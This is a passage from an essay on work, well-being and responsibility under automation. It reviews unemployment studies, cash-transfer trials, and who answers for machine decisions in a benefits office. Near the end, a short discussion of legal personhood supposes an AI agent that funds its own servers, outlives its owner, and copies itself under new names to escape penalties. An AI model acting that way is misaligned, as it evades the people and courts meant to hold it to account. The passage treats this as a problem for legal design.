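The best-known account of what a job supplies besides pay comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s she studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile mill, had closed at the start of the Great Depression. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) recounts that by 1932 three quarters of the families there had nobody in work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and stopped going to cultural events. Unemployed men walked more slowly in the street and stopped more often. One woman who longed to return to the factory said, "It's not only for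 the money."

Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory, the latent deprivation model. Pay is the obvious function of a job, but jobs also have five "latent" functions that nobody designed them to have:

- **Time structure:** A job divides up the day, the week and the year. People who have followed timetables since nursery school find it hard to make their own.
- **Social contact:** Workers regularly meet people from outside their family.
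- **Collective purpose:** Workers can feel useful to others and part of something larger than themselves.
- **Status:** Almost any job earns more respect than unemployment does.
- **Activity:** Employers set goals that get people moving. Jahoda thought that most people drift into idleness when nobody else sets them any.

Jahoda believed that everyone needs these five things, and that hobbies and volunteering rarely supply enough of them. If she was right, a secure income would not be enough for people who had lost their work to machines. The main rival view is that unemployment hurts because, unlike retirement, it carries a stigma.

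### Gaps between people with and without jobs

Unemployed people have worse mental health, on average, than people with jobs. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. The average difference in distress was 0.51 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 70 percent of employed people are less distressed than the average unemployed person. About 34 percent of the unemployed had psychological problems, compared with 16 percent of the employed.

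Part of the difference arises because distressed people are more likely to lose jobs and slower to find new ones, but Paul and Moser found these effects to be weak. The natural experiments and the studies that followed people over time indicated that unemployment itself causes distress. It harmed men more than women, and manual workers more than office workers. The harm was also greater in countries with weak unemployment protection, which suggests that lost income accounts for some of it.

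Paul, Scholl and colleagues tested Jahoda's theory in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023) by pooling 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The table shows how far unemployed and retired people fall short of employed people on each function, in standard deviations. The last column shows how strongly each function predicts mental health when the other five stay the same.

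| What a job supplies | Gap for unemployed people | Gap for retired people | Weight for mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | no clear gap | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Retired people lack about as much as unemployed people do, averaged over Jahoda's five latent functions of work, but what they lack matters less. They mostly lack company and activity, which have the smallest weights, while unemployed people lack status, money and a timetable. A simple reading of Jahoda, which implies that both groups should feel about equally bad, leaves out these differences in weight.

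Multiplying each gap by its weight and summing the results predicts a shortfall in mental health of about 0.46 for unemployed people and 0.19 for retired people. The first figure is close to the 0.51 that Paul and Moser found. Money accounts for a little under a third of the predicted shortfall for unemployed people, and status for about a quarter. The calculation is rough because the weights are correlations. Depression, for example, can cause people to stop seeing their friends as well as result from it. The six functions together also explain only 19 percent of the variation in mental health.

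Students in higher education are the group in these studies most like Bostrom's children, and they score just 0.18 standard deviations below employed people on the latent functions. Homemakers do not differ significantly from employed people. Paul and colleagues warn against taking these results as good news for life without a job. Education prepares people for work and resembles it, with timetables, classmates and goals that somebody else sets. Many homemakers are on parental leave with a job to go back to. Both groups may therefore be getting some of the benefits of employment indirectly.

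### Retiring from unemployment

When long-term unemployed people start drawing a pension, they spend their days much as before, but their status changes because nobody expects them to have a job any more.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) used a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. They compared 696 people who retired after long-term unemployment with about 2,100 who retired from a job. On a scale from 0 to 10, the unemployed group's average life satisfaction rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired. The employed group's average stayed at 7.2, although their daily lives changed far more.

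A pension might also bring relief from job hunting or a little extra money. Average household income, adjusted for family size, rose by about 6 percent for the long-term unemployed. Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for changes in income and health and for job searching, and still found that long-term unemployed men gained 0.41 points compared with similar men retiring from work. The gain was close to zero for women without earlier spells of unemployment. In a poster, Hetschko and colleagues report an even larger gain for people whose retirement was imposed from outside, so the gain is unlikely to come from people choosing a good moment to retire.

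The researchers attribute the gain to a change in social norms, since people of working age are expected to work and retired people are not. In their VoxEU summary, *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, they go further and argue that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment. That may be too strong, at least for women. A pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit, and a measure of current income would miss the relief of knowing the money will keep coming.

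Other evidence points to norms. Hetschko and colleagues cite studies from Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany in which the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs narrows where local unemployment is high. They also cite a study in which the gap was smaller in regions where fewer voters supported cutting unemployment benefits. But *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a meta-analysis of 104 studies, found that neither the unemployment rate nor the level of benefits changed the link between unemployment and mental health. The regional studies are probably the better guide to the effect of norms, because they compare places within one country, while the studies in a meta-analysis differ in many other ways. High unemployment also makes a new job harder to find, though, which could cancel out some of the relief of knowing that many others are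 out of work too.

The apparent harm of unemployment also depends on what researchers measure. In a 2010 study by Knabe and others, also cited in *Changing Identity*, long-term unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole than employed people, but felt about as good over the course of a day. They felt sadder during any given activity but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. Without the stigma of unemployment, people like these might be doing fairly well.

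### Paid work and cash in a refugee camp

A trial among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh varied what participants did while keeping their income the same. The refugees had fled mass violence in Myanmar, and Bangladesh did not allow them to take formal jobs. Of the participants, 11 percent had worked in the previous month. Participants overall spent an average of eight hours a day on "leisure", which included napping and sitting idle.

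Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 adults into three groups. One group got an eight-week job walking around their part of the camp four times a day and tallying what their neighbours were doing. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week on average. A second group received the same amount of money just for answering a weekly survey, and the third answered the survey for a small fee.

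The researchers combined several measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into one index. Compared with the third group, the job raised the index by 0.21 units, while the cash raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.06. The job reduced depression severity by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than the others when the trial began. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where people can't easily inflate their scores to please an interviewer.

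At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70 percent were willing to work it for nothing, and more than half turned down roughly $2.50, about as much as the average participant had in savings, to do so. (The working paper's detailed results put this last share at 55 percent, while the published abstract gives 66 percent.)

Hussam and colleagues tried to explain why work improved well-being, but ruled out less than they had hoped. Workers did not have noticeably more company on the days they worked. A calendar marking their working days in advance made no difference, and people who had been idler before the trial did not benefit more. But well-being fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for each day since a person last worked, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from having the title of "employee".

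The clearest sign of a mechanism came from how participants rated their own value to their family compared with that of its most respected member. Men rated themselves higher when they had the job and lower when they received only the cash. Women rated themselves higher in both cases. Men in this community are traditionally the breadwinners, so the cash may have reminded them of a role they could not fill.

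Unemployed people in Germany felt better about their lives when retirement changed what was expected of them, even though their days stayed the same. Refugees in the camp felt better when they were given paid work, but the same money without the work did little for them. The difference may be partly that a German pensioner can fill the day with trips, gardening and television, while a refugee in a crowded camp has few such options. But the camp job may also have helped partly by giving people status, making them feel that they counted for something at home. The effects of activity and status are hard to separate when people value an activity because it makes them useful to someone.

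### One day a week

The camp job took about seven and a half hours a week, close to the amount that seems to be enough to benefit mental health in Britain. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues analysed a British survey of 84,993 people between 2009 and 2018. They compared each person's mental health with and without paid work, which removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as temperament and upbringing. They also adjusted for household income.

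Kamerāde and colleagues found that when unemployed people moved into a job of eight hours a week or less, men got roughly 60 percent of the mental health gain that came with a standard full-time job of 36 to 40 hours, and women got roughly 80 percent. On a scale from 0 to 36, men's scores rose by 1.11 points with the short job and 1.78 with the full-time job, while women's rose by 0.93 and 1.16. Among people who already had jobs, they found no number of hours that was clearly best.

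One exception was men who had been out of the labour market altogether, for example because of illness, whose mental health showed no clear improvement until they worked more than 32 hours a week. Another was women's life satisfaction, which barely changed with work except at 20 to 24 hours. Some people may take a small job because their lives are already improving, so the researchers checked whether earlier well-being predicted later working hours. In most cases it did not.

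A job of six hours a week cannot do much to structure the rest of the week. If it brings most of the mental health benefit of work, the time structure Jahoda described probably matters less than the status of having a job. But six hours could also provide some company and a sense of purpose, so this does not prove that status is what matters.

Kamerāde and colleagues suggest sharing out the remaining work, perhaps in weeks as short as the fifteen hours Keynes predicted. This seems sensible while some work remains. If machines did everything better and more cheaply, somebody would have to keep the one-day-a-week jobs going on purpose, and everyone would know it. The tallying job in the camp was created for an experiment and still helped the refugees who did it, but they worked for an aid organisation and had reason to think their counts were useful.

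### Lottery prizes and monthly cheques

Studies of windfalls show how money affects people who can still work. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a big draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had not won them. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect lasted more than a decade without fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

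The Swedish results suggest that people do not simply get used to being rich, which is encouraging for Bostrom. But winners could keep their jobs, work fewer hours or quit, and the study does not isolate those who quit. The results also fit the camp trial, where cash raised life satisfaction but did little for depression. Money seems to improve people's satisfaction with their lives more reliably than their mood.

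A large trial run by OpenResearch in two US states found less benefit. It paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients rated their well-being higher in the first year, but that it then fell back to the comparison group's level. A companion paper on health, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, reports that the improvement in mental health had also gone by the second year.

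The recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year, and Vivalt and colleagues found that other productive activities did not appear to make up for the moderate fall in work. This may not support Jahoda's view that people drift without outside goals, because "productive" can leave out a lot. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, report that parents in the same trial spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. Miller, in *New Research*, a summary of papers by one of the trial's economists, also mentions some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important.

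The Swedish and American results may differ because a lottery prize is permanent and the monthly payments had an end date. A person who knows that $1,000 a month will stop in two years still has to worry about what happens after that. The prizes were also large, and the American recipients were poor enough that they spent much of the money on everyday expenses.

Neither study comes close to testing life without work. In the American trial, 58 percent of participants had jobs at the start, according to Pathways to Work, a US government website that reviews such studies. Other cash programmes have the same limitation. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients. Across the 30 randomised trials with published employment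 results, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Most of these trials therefore provide little evidence about how people would live if they stopped working.

### When everyone else still has a job

The main weakness of all this evidence is that the people studied lived in societies where most others still worked, or had themselves grown up expecting to work. If Susskind is right that work matters so much to people because their society is built around it, the link between work and well-being may be weaker in a society that isn't.

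The studies could therefore make life without work look worse than it would be. An unemployed person today fails to do what nearly everyone else does and what others expect of him. Without that expectation, much of the gap in status might disappear, as it seems to for pensioners. Attitudes to work have varied a great deal. Susskind mentions a law in ancient Thebes that barred people from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years, so a Theban with no occupation may have felt no shame about it.

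The opposite error is also possible, because people without jobs today benefit from other people's work. A retired man can meet his daughter for lunch because her office gives her an hour off. His golf club has staff, his weekends still feel different from his weekdays, and his former colleagues have office gossip to share. Schools give children a timetable partly because their parents have one, and because employers will later want people who can keep to one. If nearly everyone stopped working, many of these arrangements might weaken together, an effect that can't be detected by studying individuals who stop working while most others continue.

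Marienthal is the closest example of a whole community losing its work. Most families there were unemployed, which should have reduced the shame of being out of work, and the library stayed open, but people still withdrew from public life. This seems to count against the idea that stigma causes most of the harm of unemployment, although the villagers were also very poor, and hunger may have made them lose interest in things like reading even without stigma.

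The refugee camp is similar in some respects. Hardly anyone there had a job, so being idle was normal, yet a small job still helped a good deal. Local norms alone cannot explain the benefit. But men brought up to be breadwinners still judge themselves by that standard after they arrive in a camp, and such standards would probably take a generation or more to fade.

### A study that would separate stigma from lost institutions

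To tell the two errors apart, researchers would have to vary how many people in a community stop working, and also whether anyone replaces the shared routines that work used to provide. They could invite small towns to volunteer and then assign them at random to four groups:

| | No new institutions | New shared institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **A few residents stop working** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
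| **Nearly all residents stop working** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Those who stopped would receive their old earnings for at least ten years, since with a shorter promise they would worry about the payments ending. They would also have to give up paid work, because otherwise most would probably keep working, as people did in the cash trials. Outside staff and machines would keep the hospital, shops and power supply running. In groups 2 and 4, organisers would set up things like choirs, sports leagues, workshops and a common weekly timetable.

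The design must vary both how many people stop working and whether new institutions replace the old ones, because lower stigma and the loss of shared routines could cancel out. Suppose that stigma lowers the well-being of each person without work by 0.3 points when only a few people stop working (group 1). When nearly everyone stops (group 3), stigma lowers it by only 0.1, but the loss of shared routines lowers it by another 0.2. The total loss is the same in both groups, so a researcher who compared only those two would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference how many others work. In group 4, where new institutions had replaced the old ones, the loss would be only 0.1. Group 2 would show whether choirs and sports leagues make everyone happier, whether or not their neighbours work.

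The researchers would need to record people's moods during the day as well as their overall life satisfaction, because the German and Swedish results suggest that one can change without the other. They should also ask people how they think their neighbours see them, to check whether stigma falls when more people stop working.

A cheaper first step would be to extend the camp trial. It involved only five people in each block of about 200 adults, so having work was unusual. In a new trial, researchers could offer the same job to half the adults in some blocks and to only a few in others. They could also tell some workers that an aid agency would use their counts, and tell others, truthfully, that nobody would. If workers who knew their counts wouldn't be used benefited just as much as the others, people might not need their work to be useful to anyone, but if they benefited much less, made-up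 jobs would be a poor substitute for needed ones.

Even the town study would start with adults who had grown up expecting to work and could see on television that the rest of the country still worked. Their children would provide better evidence, but only after about twenty years.

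## Who answers for work that machines do

Even if machines made every decision in a benefits office, a ministry might still employ someone to sign the letters, so that an applicant who had lost an allowance could complain to a person. Whether this would be real work or a made-up job depends on what the signature commits the official to. Signing presumably means taking responsibility, but people use that word for at least five different things.

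### Five meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a machine wrongly classifies a woman's lodger as her husband, counts his wages as household income, and so denies her a disability allowance, and an official signs the refusal letter.

| Meaning of "responsible" | In the benefits case | Can a rule settle who has it? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The machine's mistake and the official's signature both led to the refusal | No, this is a question of fact |
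| Deserving blame or praise | The official saw the mistake and signed anyway | No, it depends on knowledge and control |
| Legal liability | The ministry has to pay the missing money | Yes |
| Answerability | The woman can ask the official why, and the official can explain or change the decision | Partly |
| A duty to see that things go well | The official has to look for mistakes before letters go out | Yes, but carrying it out takes time and skill |

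In 1968, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed different kinds of responsibility. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) revises his list for machines. It lists a public body's duty to explain itself to citizens separately, because governments that buy AI systems hand some of their discretion to analysts in private companies, whose work the public can't easily examine.

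A parliament can decide who pays. It could make the ministry liable for every wrong refusal, even when nobody had been careless, and it could make checking letters one of the official's duties. But no law can make a careful official deserve blame for a mistake they couldn't have spotted. A law can only partly secure answerability. It can name the official as the person to ask, but if the official doesn't know why the machine refused the woman, they can't tell her.

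### Matthias and the lift on the 34th floor

A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine causes an outcome and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary rule that a machine's operator is responsible as long as it works as specified, and its manufacturer is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. The rule is fair because people who know what a device will do can control it.

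Machines that keep learning while in use weaken that control. In one of Matthias's examples, the lift system in an office tower adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Programmers can read older software line by line and correct the fault, but they can only test how a neural network behaves. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

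This is convincing about blame for one particular delay, but much less convincing about liability, which Matthias mostly treats together with moral responsibility. A law could make the manufacturer pay for missed meetings. People can also deserve blame for an earlier choice. The owner of a tiger cannot predict whom it will bite, but deserves blame for keeping it in a flat. Matthias allows for something like this in a footnote, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

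Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the problem is older than learning machines, since large bureaucracies have always been able to do harm for which no single member is clearly to blame. A self-driving car crash might involve the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and several public agencies, each with a reasonable excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci still think this gap in responsibility matters, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, and victims may get no compensation or may look for a scapegoat. A public fund could compensate victims, but it would not make anyone more careful.

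### Too many people to ask

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks there are too many responsible people, not too few. He adapts an example from Bernard Williams in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong and deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have stopped in time.

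On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Part of answering is showing that they took care, which can clear them of blame. Under strict liability in law, by contrast, a person may have to pay however careful they were.

In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer, Carol, writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because both problems occur together. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash. On his view, adding testers, regulators and designers does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. In practice, nobody can question them all, and picking out a few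 seems arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to answer, which would let others hold that person to account without treating them unfairly.

This is a good reply to Matthias about accidents, where an honest "I did what I could" may be all that anyone can offer. It helps less with the woman who has lost her allowance, because she wants to know why she was refused and to have a chance to get the decision reversed. Kiener can also point to many answerable people because people still design, test and regulate the machines. If machines took over most of that work, there would be fewer people like Carol, and perhaps the only person left to answer would be a minister who had approved the system years earlier.

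### Experiments on human and AI teams

Observers may hold someone responsible even if philosophers can't identify anyone who is. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with a total of 1,801 participants. They read about a two-member team at a bank that had mishandled loan applications. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and participants weren't told which member had made the mistake. They then used a slider to divide responsibility between one human employee and their teammate, from 0 (all on the teammate) to 100 (all on the employee).

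| Study and mistake | Participants | Whose responsibility they rated | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2: falsified client finances | 602, shared with the next row | Another employee's | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3: loans that clients could not repay | 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
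| 4: discriminatory lending | 601, shared with the next row | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, people put more responsibility on the human when the teammate was an AI system. The increase ranged from 7 to about 14 points, and it appeared even when participants were judging themselves and had a strong incentive to blame the machine.

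Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, because people see the AI system as following instructions and the human as free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point average shift in ratings. That is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The later studies found no sign that the shift came from people feeling threatened by AI or seeing less of a mind in it.

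The studies used imagined cases from a single industry, and the researchers did not preregister them. The slider had only two ends, so participants could not assign responsibility to the bank's managers or to the company that sold the software. Some may have chosen the human simply because a program seemed an odd thing to hold responsible. In the first study, people working with AI gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility. The experiments suggest that an official who signs a machine's decisions may get more of the blame than one who shares the work with a colleague, without having any more control. Nyilasy and colleagues advise employers to decide in advance who can override the system, when to refer a case upwards, and which of its recommendations are binding.

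### Credit and agency

The experiments covered only mistakes, and credit may be harder to get than blame. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe a positive counterpart of the responsibility gap, in which something good happens and no person can claim it as an achievement. They judge an achievement by how valuable the result is, how far the person rather than luck caused it, how much effort or time the person put in, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation tends to weaken the first three but has little effect on the last.

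How much automation weakens people's claims to credit depends on what they still do. People who repair the machines are like a touring band's road crew, who are needed for the show but don't perform in it. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may walk all day, but has no part in the planning. People who design a product and leave machines to build it keep the most credit, though there are few such jobs. Even designers can lose their claim when a machine does something they didn't think of, as AlphaGo did with the moves that beat Lee Sedol.

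Automation could also make room for better achievements. An official who no longer had to add up incomes might spend the morning sorting out a family's finances after a death. This objection is fair as long as machines leave the harder cases to people. If machines take those too, Danaher and Nyholm consider whether employers could make up for the loss with more independence, new skills and good company at work, but they doubt that this would mean much to someone whose only task was to staple sheets of paper together.

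Danaher worries more broadly in *Automation and Utopia* that people will become moral patients, "passive recipients of well-being, not active agents of change". A moral patient is someone whose interests count, and an agent is someone who acts and can answer for it. Everyone is both, and being a patient is often welcome. For example, the woman with the lodger would be better off if the right allowance arrived each month without an application.

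She would lose something more important if machines also decided what counts as a disability and how much the country should spend on it, because citizens can now argue, campaign and vote on these questions. Danaher's virtual utopia would only partly help, because people could excel at its games and still have no say in how the world outside was run.

### Yao on what people would stop learning

People who never make such decisions may also forget how to make them. Kai Yao, of the University of Edinburgh, examines this danger in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, published in July 2026. If AI's mistakes were the only reason to learn, every improvement in AI would weaken the case for learning. Yao therefore imagines a machine that carries out any specified task perfectly and asks what people would still need to learn.

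The answer depends on what becomes obsolete. A task, such as grinding grain or steering by the stars, is obsolete when most people no longer need to do it. A skill is obsolete when the technique is no longer worth teaching, though skills often survive in a narrower form. For example, a doctor who leaves dosage calculations to software still needs to notice when a number makes no medical sense. A practice that forms judgment would be obsolete only if people no longer needed that judgment or could acquire it another way. Yao thinks people are too quick to conclude that a practice is obsolete because a task is. A machine can produce a student's essay, but writing essays is also how students learn to weigh evidence and notice weak arguments.

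Yao uses "capacity dissolution" to describe cases where the output continues but people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair it. Unlike ordinary loss of skill, it can happen while a few specialists can still do the work. It can also happen where there is a formal appeals process, if nobody has learned to use it well. At first it looks like progress, as essays become more polished, hospital summaries more complete and benefit decisions faster. The trouble appears later, for example when a caseworker cannot tell an applicant why she is ineligible. Each successful handover to a machine also removes a chance for someone to practise the judgment needed to supervise the next one.

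Yao names five capacities that people need to keep:

- Setting ends means being able to say what a system is for and to change it. Software can speed up a city's traffic, but somebody has to ask whether speed matters more than the safety of pedestrians.
- Giving reasons means connecting a result to considerations that other people can examine. A probability score does not do this unless someone can question what lies behind it.
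- Contesting means being able to challenge a decision, and the assumptions behind it, with a real chance of a remedy.
- Refusing or revising means being able to stop using a system and do the work another way. An opt-out that brings months of delay does not count.
- Participating means taking part in the shared activities through which people learn to judge, such as a case conference where junior doctors watch senior ones deal with uncertainty.

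Not everyone would need all five in every field. A tenant can challenge a housing decision without understanding the algorithm, as long as they can reach someone who does understand it and can get the decision changed. Yao fears that each person in the chain will assume somebody else still understands the work. Yao wants institutions to ask, before they adopt a system, "what will people stop learning if this system works?" Often the loss will be harmless. Where it is not, the institution could keep some manual practice or make people explain a decision before they approve it. Universities could accept an essay written with AI but ask the student to defend the choice of sources and reply to a new objection.

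Yao calls this "post-instrumental learning", but doesn't use "post-instrumental" in Bostrom's sense. Yao says the learning still has a practical use, because people need it to supervise what they have delegated. For example, an official who learns how eligibility rules work in order to catch unjust refusals is learning for an instrumental reason.

### Does a perfect machine lack authority?

Yao imagines a machine that does every task perfectly but has no rightful authority to choose the purposes, decide whose interests count or settle who must answer for the result. Yao openly makes this true "by stipulation". It follows that people have to choose the purposes and need the capacities to do so, but most of that conclusion was already in the assumption.

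Yao does offer one independent reason, that doing a task well cannot show that the task is legitimate. This seems right. A brilliant foreign judge cannot simply start passing sentences in another country's court, because a judge's authority comes from being appointed.

But people could appoint a machine. Albania's government claimed to have made an AI agent its minister for public procurement, as part of a campaign against corruption (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*). Voters might also let a machine set benefit rates, as many countries let a central bank set interest rates. Yao's stipulation excludes such a machine without showing that appointing it would be wrong.

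One reply is that voters would need to be able to take the authority back and to understand enough to know when they should. This is a good reason to keep people informed, but it doesn't support everything on Yao's list. Voters can dismiss a government without being able to draft its budget. They might also always follow a second machine's advice on whether to dismiss the first, and so keep the authority but stop using their judgment.

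Yao therefore shows that people would not become unnecessary just because machines stopped making mistakes. An argument that people must stay responsible would also need the premise that they ought to govern themselves even where a machine would govern them better. Many people believe this, and it may well be true, but it cannot be established by considering perfect execution alone.

The case for learning by practice depends on technology too. If the brain editing Bostrom describes could supply good judgment overnight, people would still need that judgment but could skip most of the exercises that now develop it. They would no longer need classroom arguments or public hearings for learning, but might still want them as places to settle things together.

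### The official who signs

For the foreseeable future, people will have to learn such judgment the slow way, and the benefits official is a good test of how much of it a signature requires. To stand behind the refusal of the disability allowance, the official would have to know:

- which facts the machine used, and where it got them;
- which fact or rule decided the case, and what would have changed the result;
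- what the rule is for, so as to recognise a case that it was never meant to cover;
- what kinds of mistake the machine tends to make.

Knowing all this is useless to someone who can only press "approve". The official would also have to be able to:

- correct a fact and have the machine decide the case again;
- overturn the result without asking the supplier and without suffering for it at the next performance review;
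- hold back similar letters if a mistake keeps recurring;
- report a bad rule to someone with the power to change it.

Finally, the official needs time to read the file, telephone the applicant and perhaps ask a colleague before the letter goes out. If there are 120 letters in an eight-hour day, the official has four minutes for each, which is hardly enough to find out who the lodger is. If 20 of the letters are refusals and the official spends 20 minutes on each, 80 minutes remain for the other 100, or 48 seconds each. The official could then properly review only the refusals before signing. That may be sensible, since a refusal usually does more harm, though a mistaken approval can lead to a demand for repayment later.

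If the official had only four minutes per letter, they would deserve little blame for missing the mistake about the lodger, and the managers who set the quota would deserve more. The ministry could still be liable for the money, and the official could still owe the woman an answer. But if Nyilasy and colleagues' results also apply to public offices, many people would blame the official anyway, because theirs is the only human name on the letter.

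Careful checking might also make the decisions worse. Suppose the machine issues 1,000 refusals and 10 are wrong. An official who reviews them all catches 6 of the mistakes but also overturns 15 correct refusals, which leaves 19 wrong decisions instead of 10. Matthias already saw that people cannot properly supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them. He also pointed out that nobody would need a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without specialists if an expert were available to check every result.

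With a machine that good, dropping the signature would be more honest. The letter could say that a machine made the decision and name an official who would hear an appeal. That official would see only disputed cases and a random sample of the rest, and could spend an hour on each. This would be real work as long as the official could find mistakes or injustices that the machine had missed. An official who can refuse to enforce an unjust rule is also some check on the government.

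The arrangement would need looking after, though. Today's appeal officers learned to recognise a strange case by handling thousands of ordinary ones. If machines handle all the ordinary ones, the next generation may start without that experience. Yao recommends giving newcomers hard cases and giving experienced staff time to review borderline ones. Some of this would be slower than leaving everything to the machine, and a ministry under pressure to save money would be tempted to cut it because nothing would go visibly wrong for several years.

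### Making the machine liable

Another possibility is to hold the machine itself legally responsible, instead of an official. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. It could make a system subject to lawsuits and penalties without giving it a vote or first settling whether it is conscious.

A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in other countries, so maritime law lets a court seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it then causes a loss, the victim has nobody to sue. A court that could treat the agent as a legal person might similarly seize its money or shut it down.

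A simpler rule would require every AI system to have a named human or corporate owner. Leibo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because owners die, disappear or conceal themselves, and an owner who can be found may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. The last problem seems the easiest to fix, since a law could make owners pay whether or not they foresaw the harm. Rules about owners seem less likely to help where no owner is left.

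Making an AI system a legal person does little for its victims if it has no money to compensate them. Leibo and colleagues look to Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. An AI system might similarly have to hold a deposit or insurance before it could do business. The cap on liability is part of the appeal, but it could leave victims short. If a system with a $1 million deposit caused $5 million in losses, its victims would recover only a fifth of that, while the owner kept whatever profit the system had already paid out. Lawmakers could make known owners liable for the rest, but then the machine's personhood would add little. A deposit in the machine's name would also conflict with Drago and Laine's proposal to forbid AI systems from owning assets, though a human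 trustee could hold the money instead.

Penalties work only if the offender cannot escape them by taking a new identity. This is hard for a person, who cannot easily change their face and family, but an AI agent might copy itself and return under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose registering agents under permanent identities, recording which agent created which, and denying unregistered agents access to the models and payment systems they need. They also cite an argument that owning property could deter AI systems, because they would have something to lose. This would depend on how each system had been trained. A fine deters a company because its managers care about profit, but a system that did not adjust its behaviour to protect its funds would continue behaving the same way until somebody switched it off.

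Legal personhood is thus mainly a way to assign liability, and it is most useful when no owner can be found. A benefits machine has an obvious owner, the ministry, which can pay for the machine's mistakes without the software becoming a legal person. Even if someone successfully sued the machine, that would not show that it deserved blame.

A machine might, however, do surprisingly well at answerability. It could immediately give the woman the reason for the refusal, at any hour and in any language, and correct the mistake about her lodger while she waited. But if she had really been married and thought it unjust to count a husband's wages, an explanation of the rule would not help her much. She would need to reach somebody with the authority to change it.

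## What standing people have when they do not contribute

Standing is a person's recognised place among other people. A woman who appeals against the loss of her disability allowance expects an official to hear her out, whether or not she has ever had a job. Her neighbours may still think less of her for living on an allowance. Both the official's treatment of her and her neighbours' opinion affect her standing, but only the official has an obligation to her.

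### Dignity, esteem and rank

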